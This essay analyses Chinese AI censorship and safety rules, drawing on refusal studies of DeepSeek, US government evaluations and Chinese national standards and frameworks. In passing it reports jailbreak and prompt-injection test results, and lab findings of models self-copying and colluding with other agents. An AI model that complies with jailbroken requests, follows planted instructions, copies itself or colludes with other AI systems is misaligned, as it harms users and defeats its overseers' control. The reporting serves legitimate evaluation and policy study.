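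The figure matches one from Promptfoo, an AI security firm, whose co-founder, Webster, explained the method in a blog post, *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*. He wrote some questions on topics the Party was likely to censor and used software to generate more, about 20 per topic and 1,360 in all. He sent them to R1 through an outside service, so he was not testing DeepSeek's app. R1 normally shows its reasoning, and Webster counted a reply as censored if the reasoning was missing. By that measure, about 85% of the replies were censored. He had chosen the questions to provoke refusals, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would meet censorship.

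Another problem with the list is that a cautious American model might also decline some of its prompts, such as one asking how to bypass local media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini-high on a public set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese topics, apparently the ones R1 had refused in Webster's test. The model refused around 83% of them, and Naseh and colleagues concluded that many were harmful requests with a Chinese setting.

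The filters are rarely noticeable in everyday work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts when eight models from Chinese providers were asked about company reports. All three DeepSeek models declined the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping.

Naseh and colleagues then built a cleaner set by removing any prompt that one of three American models flagged as unsafe and keeping those that R1 still censored, which left about 10,030. In nearly all of these cases R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock reply praising China's position; it refused outright in under 3%. To compare subjects more fairly, they also wrote 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored every question in 66 categories, and two thirds of the questions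 about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign. The screened prompts are much better evidence of specifically Chinese limits than Webster's list. The researchers describe no such screening for the newer questions, so American models might have refused some of those too.

### From Bletchley to Party talking points

Vice President JD Vance set out the new American government's position at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not AI safety, which had been the theme at Bletchley. He warned against partnerships with authoritarian regimes that export cheap, subsidised technology, and promised that American AI would not become a tool of authoritarian censorship. He did not name DeepSeek, but nearly all listeners probably understood that he was referring to it.

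In its July AI Action Plan, the White House told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate leading Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. CAISI was the renamed US AI Safety Institute, whose head had taken part in the Geneva talks with China on AI risks a year earlier. Washington was now talking less about catastrophic risk, so Beijing's professed interest in it was bound to count for less there.

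CAISI published its results in September. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (NIST is CAISI's parent agency), it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Three of the findings bear on the complaints above:

- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models did.
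- When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- Agents built on that same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

"Four times as many" is hard to interpret without knowing how many, but a later test helps. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, reported the average share of Party talking points that a model's answers agreed with. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. Its Chinese score was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. CAISI had expanded its question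 set since September, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. A quarter of the talking points is still a lot, but it gives a different impression from 85% because it measures agreement with the Party rather than refusals to answer.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the September results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. He was promoting American AI as well as reporting a finding, which is a reason to look at the individual measurements rather than the summary. But the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be explained by biased presentation.

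### The app and the downloaded model

Early testers disagreed about how heavily DeepSeek censored, partly because they were using different versions. Full R1 is too large for an ordinary laptop, so DeepSeek also released small "distilled" versions, which are Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama models trained on R1's output. Fortune (2025) ran one of these on a MacBook, and the model answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs. This test did not show how R1 itself would answer without its filters.

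| What the user runs | Where the limits are | What testers found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | In the model, plus filters on DeepSeek's servers | Refusals and Party-line answers; some answers vanish midway |
| Full R1 on someone else's computers | In the model | Mostly stock Party-line replies |
| Small distilled versions | Whatever passed from R1 into the smaller model | Under 0.5% of Naseh and colleagues' prompts censored |
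| Copies that others have retrained | Whatever the new developer leaves in | Far fewer refusals |

The server filters do not apply when someone runs the model elsewhere. The limits in the weights are in every copy, but other developers can change them. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups have retrained or edited R1 so that it answers political questions and keeps most of its ability.

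Removing refusals may be easier than removing a slant. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, urged testers to look for "guidance", the Party's term for steering opinion through emphasis and selection as well as deletion. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reported that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove this guidance. That is consistent with the successes with R1, since a model can answer every question about Taiwan and still lean towards Beijing.

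DeepSeek's V3, a general-purpose model released a month before R1, censored about 13% of the 10,030 prompts. Naseh and colleagues had selected those prompts because R1 censored them, so almost any other model would censor fewer of them. The difference therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek tightened its controls between the two releases.

### The claim that safety means control

In December 2025, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute published the fullest statement of the view that Chinese AI regulation is a means of political control. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) argued in *The party's AI* that in China AI safety "denotes a system of political control in which safety serves the state". The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for the study.

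Ryan and colleagues tested AI models with pictures, which earlier researchers had largely ignored. They collected 200 images, 160 on 12 sensitive topics such as the Hong Kong protests and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and 40 as controls. They asked four Chinese models and two American ones to describe each image and explain its likely meaning, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and ran every test three times.

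A model's responses depended heavily on which company hosted it. Qwen responded to fewer than 30% of the sensitive prompts through Alibaba's international cloud service, but through an American host it responded to 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese. The refusals that remained on the American host probably come from the model itself. Alibaba's filter also blocked some pictures of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches.

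When the Chinese models did respond, they tended to leave things out. Shown images of the Tiananmen massacre, they avoided words such as "crackdown" and "reform", which the American models used more often. Models from the same country also differed. DeepSeek's VL2, the image-reading model in the study, answered nearly everything and showed weaker signs of censorship than Qwen or Baidu's Ernie, perhaps because it was too small to recognise what the images showed. ChatGPT also showed clear signs of moderating its answers, while Google's Gemini was the most open.

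The experiment supports the claim that Chinese models censor images, but the larger claim, about what safety means in China, rests on documents. Ryan and colleagues cite a national standard that sorts the risks of generative AI into 31 types in five groups, the largest of which is violations of socialist values. They also cite a companion set of test questions that classifies "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as one of these violations. This is strong evidence that political conformity is an important part of the official definition of safety.

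Ryan and colleagues go too far when they write that China defines safety "not as protecting users from harm or bias", because some of the categories they list do protect users from these. By their own account, the standard's four groups besides conformity cover discrimination and security threats, commercial violations, privacy, and false information. The standard also requires a model to refuse fewer than 5% of acceptable questions, including neutral ones about culture and history.

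### Suspicion of a global plan

On 26 July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which describes AI as a public good to be governed for safety and shared benefit. The free-speech researchers Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) read the plan in light of Chinese censorship and argued, in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, that democracies should judge it by what China does at home. Working with local experts, they had compared how well AI laws and policies protect free expression in the United States, the European Union, Brazil, South Korea, India and China, and China ranked last.

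They are right that a government's domestic record is relevant to its proposals for other countries. But their evidence of censorship is Chinese laws, the country's internet filtering and DeepSeek's refusals to answer, and they quote no clause of the plan that would require other countries to censor anything. They also list a ban on content that disrupts the "economic and social order" among the rules for chatbots, although the regulator dropped that wording from the final text in 2023.

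Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also criticised democracies, citing American state laws on political deepfakes, a White House order against "woke AI" and the vague duties in European law to reduce harm to society. They objected to governments deciding what AI may say, and considered China the worst case. The Human Rights Foundation (2026) later applied the argument to diplomacy, warning that guardrails agreed between the United States and China must not mean "ignoring the CCP's censorship, surveillance, and repression".

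### What a refusal can prove

A chatbot's refusal to discuss Tiananmen is good evidence that Chinese content rules, or the fear of breaking them, shape the product. It cannot show that political control is all the authorities want, because asking a model only about politics reveals nothing about the rules on fraud, privacy or dangerous weapons.

The best-designed of these tests, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), gave ten models identical requests and changed only the setting, from China to a foreign or fictional country. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China, so general caution cannot explain the refusals. The Chinese models also refused requests to help people organise more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Studies of Chinese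 social media had found that censors had the same priority.

Even so, Liu and colleagues say they cannot show that regulation caused any of it. Chinese and American models differ in their training data and their developers' choices, as well as in the laws that apply to them. DeepSeek also had reasons outside the AI rules to please the leadership. Its founder met Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025 and in February attended a symposium chaired by Xi. By the end of that month, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), 72 local governments were adapting DeepSeek's model for their services.

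CAISI's jailbreak result is more direct evidence of whether Beijing also wants to prevent serious harm. If Chinese regulators had pressed developers as hard about malicious use as about Taiwan, a leading model would probably not comply with 94% of malicious requests. Anthropic (2025), an American competitor of DeepSeek, told the House committee in written answers that Chinese models such as DeepSeek's "often lack basic safeguards". This complaint is separate from censorship and arguably does more damage to the claim that China cares about safety, because it concerns the harms that Chinese scientists and diplomats had said they feared.

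When R1 came out, neither China's binding rules nor American federal law required tests for dangerous abilities, and the American companies had built their safeguards largely by choice. DeepSeek's weak safeguards therefore show that it had done less than the American companies and that the Chinese state had not yet made it do more. Chinese officials may have worried about the risk but put catching up with the United States first. The political limits were not especially solid either. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to trick.

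## Did Chinese regulation change, or mainly the way it was read?

In December 2024, a month before it released R1, DeepSeek joined sixteen other Chinese companies in a public pledge on AI safety. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Scott Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment called the pledge part of a "surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States. The following July, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) ran the headline "China cares about the same safety risks as us" in *Import AI 422*. Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied that the tests Chinese chatbots must pass put the Party's political security first.

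Singer, Clark and Colville disagreed less than it seems, because they were reading different documents. Singer wrote about a voluntary pledge, Clark about a laboratory's research paper and Colville about a technical standard.

### The pledge and the research paper

Singer compared the pledge with the Seoul Commitments, which sixteen companies had made at an AI summit in May 2024. In both, companies promised to look for severe threats by attacking their own models ("red-teaming"), disclose what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal safety bodies. Some of the wording was identical, so the Chinese drafters probably worked from the Seoul text. Singer also thought the organiser mattered. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry ran the pledge, and an earlier pledge from the same alliance had contributed to the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

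He conceded that the Seoul signatories were meant to set red lines and say what they would do if a model crossed one, while the Chinese text concentrates on data security, infrastructure and open-source models. Without red lines, a company can find a serious problem and release the model anyway. DeepSeek's signature evidently did not guarantee strong safeguards, since its models did poorly in the American jailbreak tests nine months later.

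Clark's evidence was a report of about 100 pages from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The lab had tested some 20 Chinese and Western models for help with biological and chemical weapons, skill at cyberattacks, deception and the ability to self-replicate. Clark thought these risks overlapped almost one-to-one with those that American developers report on. Chinese models had some of the worst results, with Alibaba's Qwen models showing the greatest risk of uncontrolled copying and a DeepSeek model colluding most with other AI agents.

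Clark's headline overstates his article. He wrote only of "some agreement across Chinese and Western researchers about what to study", and he noted that many Chinese companies also test their models for Party doctrine. The article does not discuss regulation. Clark also cared about the rivalry between the two countries. Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025) reported a month earlier that he would tell American lawmakers the United States was poised to win the AI race.

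### Colville's reply

Colville accepted that scientists and officials on both sides were right to seek dialogue about catastrophic risks, but he complained that Western readers were taking the word "safety" in the pledge at face value. Ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to a national standard that sets out what the Chinese authorities mean by the word, and the standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024.

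One body involved in the drafting had also helped write the companion test questions. These treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism". Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two replied only that the government was working hard to preserve minority cultures, while Qwen named some programmes and also praised official efforts.

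The overlap in membership is good evidence that the companies knew the official meaning of "safety" when they signed. It is weaker evidence that they meant only that, since a company can help write a content test it will have to pass anyway and still worry about biological weapons. Colville also stretched Singer's argument a little, because the "strong similarity" Singer described was between two sets of commitments, not between Chinese and international thinking in general.

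### What the standard tests

Colville's main evidence was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued in April 2025. It took effect on 1 November. Tech Jacks Solutions lists it as a recommended standard rather than a mandatory one, but it is meant to support the CAC's filing process, so a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has a strong reason to follow it.

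The company has to write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 types of risk on the official list and every language and medium the service offers. It must update the questions at least once a month. For the test, it draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and staff check the model's answers by hand. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company then repeats the test using software to judge the answers.

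The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each type of risk, and for some types a minimum number of keywords for the company's filters. Multiplying each minimum by the number of types it applies to gives the totals below.

| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions | Minimum keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 900 |
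| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | None set |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | 140 | None set |
| Unreliable or inaccurate answers | 2 | 40 | None set |
| Left to the company | – | 870 | 7,500 |
| Total | 31 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Discrimination is therefore the largest group by number of types, ahead of political content. Even within the socialist values group, only three of the eight types are plainly about the Party's hold on power: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or social instability. The others include terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which American companies also restrict. Other parts of the standard are ordinary consumer protection, such as a rule that users must be able to reach the setting that stops the company training on their messages in no more than four clicks.

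The same numbers also give Colville's view considerable support. Socialist values come first in the list and need twice as many keywords per type as discrimination. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate bank of at least 500 questions, which need only cover socialist values and discrimination. If a question about public art can count as a test for terrorism, counting the types understates how political the test is. A company could also use all 870 spare questions on politics, which would raise the political share of the minimum bank from 20% to about 64%.

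The standard's 31 risk types offer little evidence that Beijing tests for catastrophic risk. None of them covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of human control. A company could include a question about nerve gas under terrorism or danger to another person's health, but the standard does not require it to.

### The sentence that disappeared

An earlier version did mention such dangers. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) that February with the same 31 types of risk. One sentence contained the warning about deceptive and self-copying AI that Wasil and Durgin had noticed, along with an instruction for companies to watch for the use of AI in making malware or biological or chemical weapons. Even then, companies did not have to test for any of this,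 because the sentence was in chapter 4 and the required assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8.

The *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), which the two standards agencies released in May, already omitted the sentence, and the final text did not restore it. Perhaps the drafters wanted only requirements that an inspector could check, or perhaps officials were happy to discuss these dangers as long as companies did not have to act on them. The text that companies use for filing came to include less about catastrophic risk in the same year that some Western observers found China more concerned about it.

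Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated all three versions, and its introductory notes describe them very differently, although the list of risks hardly changes. In April 2024 it described a mixture of internationally recognised risks and others specific to the censored Chinese internet. In December it wrote that the May draft "primarily focuses on" preventing content the Party finds objectionable. In May 2026 it praised the final version's added detail on personal data and copyright and did not mention censorship. The texts differ, but not enough to explain such different summaries.

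### What TC260 writes when nobody has to comply

Four months after the catastrophic-risk sentence disappeared from the draft standard, TC260 covered such risks much more fully in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The committee warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and warned of systems that copy themselves, seek power and try "to seize control from humans". It advised developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training sets. Its idea of safety was very broad, as the same list of safety risks also includes threats to "ideological security" and foreign export restrictions that disrupt the supply of chips.

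TC260 released version 2.0 of its framework in September 2025. It added five grades of risk and a category for wider social effects such as job losses, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, thought it also discussed catastrophic risks in more depth. It now covered terrorists obtaining weapons knowledge through AI, the misuse of open-source models, and "circuit breakers" for systems that escape control. China Daily (2025) reported that a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory had written on the CAC's website that the framework was meant, among other things, to protect humanity's long-term survival.

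Sheehan and Singer noted that the framework is not binding, but argued that it still mattered because it was aimed mainly at Chinese officials and companies. TC260 had released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations meetings a week later, and had already turned parts of version 1.0 into technical standards. But the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mentioned were about labelling AI-generated content, and the chatbot standard that took effect six weeks after version 2.0 was released had no test for weapons or loss of control.

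Sheehan and Singer largely agreed with Colville about the binding rules. They wrote that control of politically sensitive content had been the "core driver" and was likely to stay in the foreground. The distinction between the binding rules and the framework often gets lost. The introduction to *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Concordia AI's Brian Tse, credits China with "national AI safety standards that explicitly address catastrophic risks". The framework does address them explicitly, but the standard that chatbots have to meet does not.

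The China AI Safety and Development Association has a similar limitation. Its founders, who include Andrew Yao, Fu Ying and Lan Xue, launched it alongside the Paris summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not test models itself, though some of its member institutions did. They believed its leading experts were genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but thought the government had probably backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expected a planned world AI organisation to replace it as China's main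 channel for those discussions.

### Companions, and the case for leniency

The CAC did move quickly towards binding rules on one risk in the framework. Version 2.0 mentioned emotional dependence on human-like AI, and in December 2025 the CAC published draft measures on AI companions. Companies would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and step in when someone showed signs of addiction. A person would have to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide, and minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional company. The draft also included the usual bans on politically harmful content, but most of the new duties were consumer protection, in the tradition of the 2021 rules on addictive design. The CAC can evidently turn a newly recognised risk into draft rules within months, so slow procedure is a less likely explanation for the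 lack of a similar draft on weapons or loss of control.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, doubts that the rules are as strict as outsiders assume. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argued that they do little to protect the Chinese public and serve largely to signal to industry that the state wants growth. She thought this leniency might give Chinese companies a short-term advantage but at the risk of accidents.

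Her argument fits the softening of the chatbot rules in 2023 and the Georgetown centre's doubts about whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard amid "cutthroat competition". It does not fit well with what entrepreneurs in Shanghai told Sheehan about the constant testing of answers. A plausible explanation for both is that the state is lenient about most things and strict about politics. The balance also shifts over time. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes policy since 2017 as a cycle between control and growth that depends on how strong China's leaders think its technology and economy are.

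### The signals of 2026

Chinese statements about catastrophic risk became more specific in 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, collected many of them in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. In July, Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, and for measures "to forestall loss of control". In September, TC260 warned in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI had begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace and might escape human control. Xinhua reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) that TC260 prepared the framework under the CAC's guidance.

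MIRI was looking for promising signals, so its collection cannot show how typical they are. None of its thirteen entries is a binding rule.

According to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), China's planning agency promised in November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That month the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

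Qiushi is written for Party officials, so this makes it harder to argue that talk of catastrophic risk is only for foreign audiences. It also strengthens the case that China's leaders are worried. Whether they regulate catastrophic risk depends on the promised legislation, and "safety standards" could again turn out to mean tests of political content.

### Why opinion moved

Changes in China's conduct explain a good part of the shift in Western views in 2023 and 2024. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and its scientists became more outspoken. These changes don't explain the swing back in 2025 well, because Chinese officials were then saying more about safety. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless AI competition at Davos on 21 January, the day after DeepSeek released R1. In the following weeks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, AI safety appeared in high-level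 government plans for public safety and emergencies.

Western observers had changed too, and some of what looked like a change in China was something they had noticed late. Singer, Elmgren and Guest trace Chinese concern about advanced AI to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and the ethical norms on human control date from 2021. Few Western commentators on the first rules showed interest in this. After ChatGPT, many more people in the West worried about frontier AI, so they looked for Chinese scientists who shared the worry.

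American politics, including Washington's turn away from concern about catastrophic risk under Trump, matters most in explaining the views of officials and legislators. But it does not explain Clark's friendly headline six months into Trump's term, or the Georgetown centre's harshest note, which was written before R1 existed. Not everyone turned against Chinese AI. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes Western enthusiasts who praised Chinese AI as the future of the technology while lawmakers and rights advocates worried about censorship.

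The best explanation for the dispute between Singer, Clark and Colville is that they chose different documents. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whose report on weapons and self-copying models so encouraged Clark, is also listed as a drafter of the February 2024 version of the standard, which includes 31 risks and keywords for socialist values.
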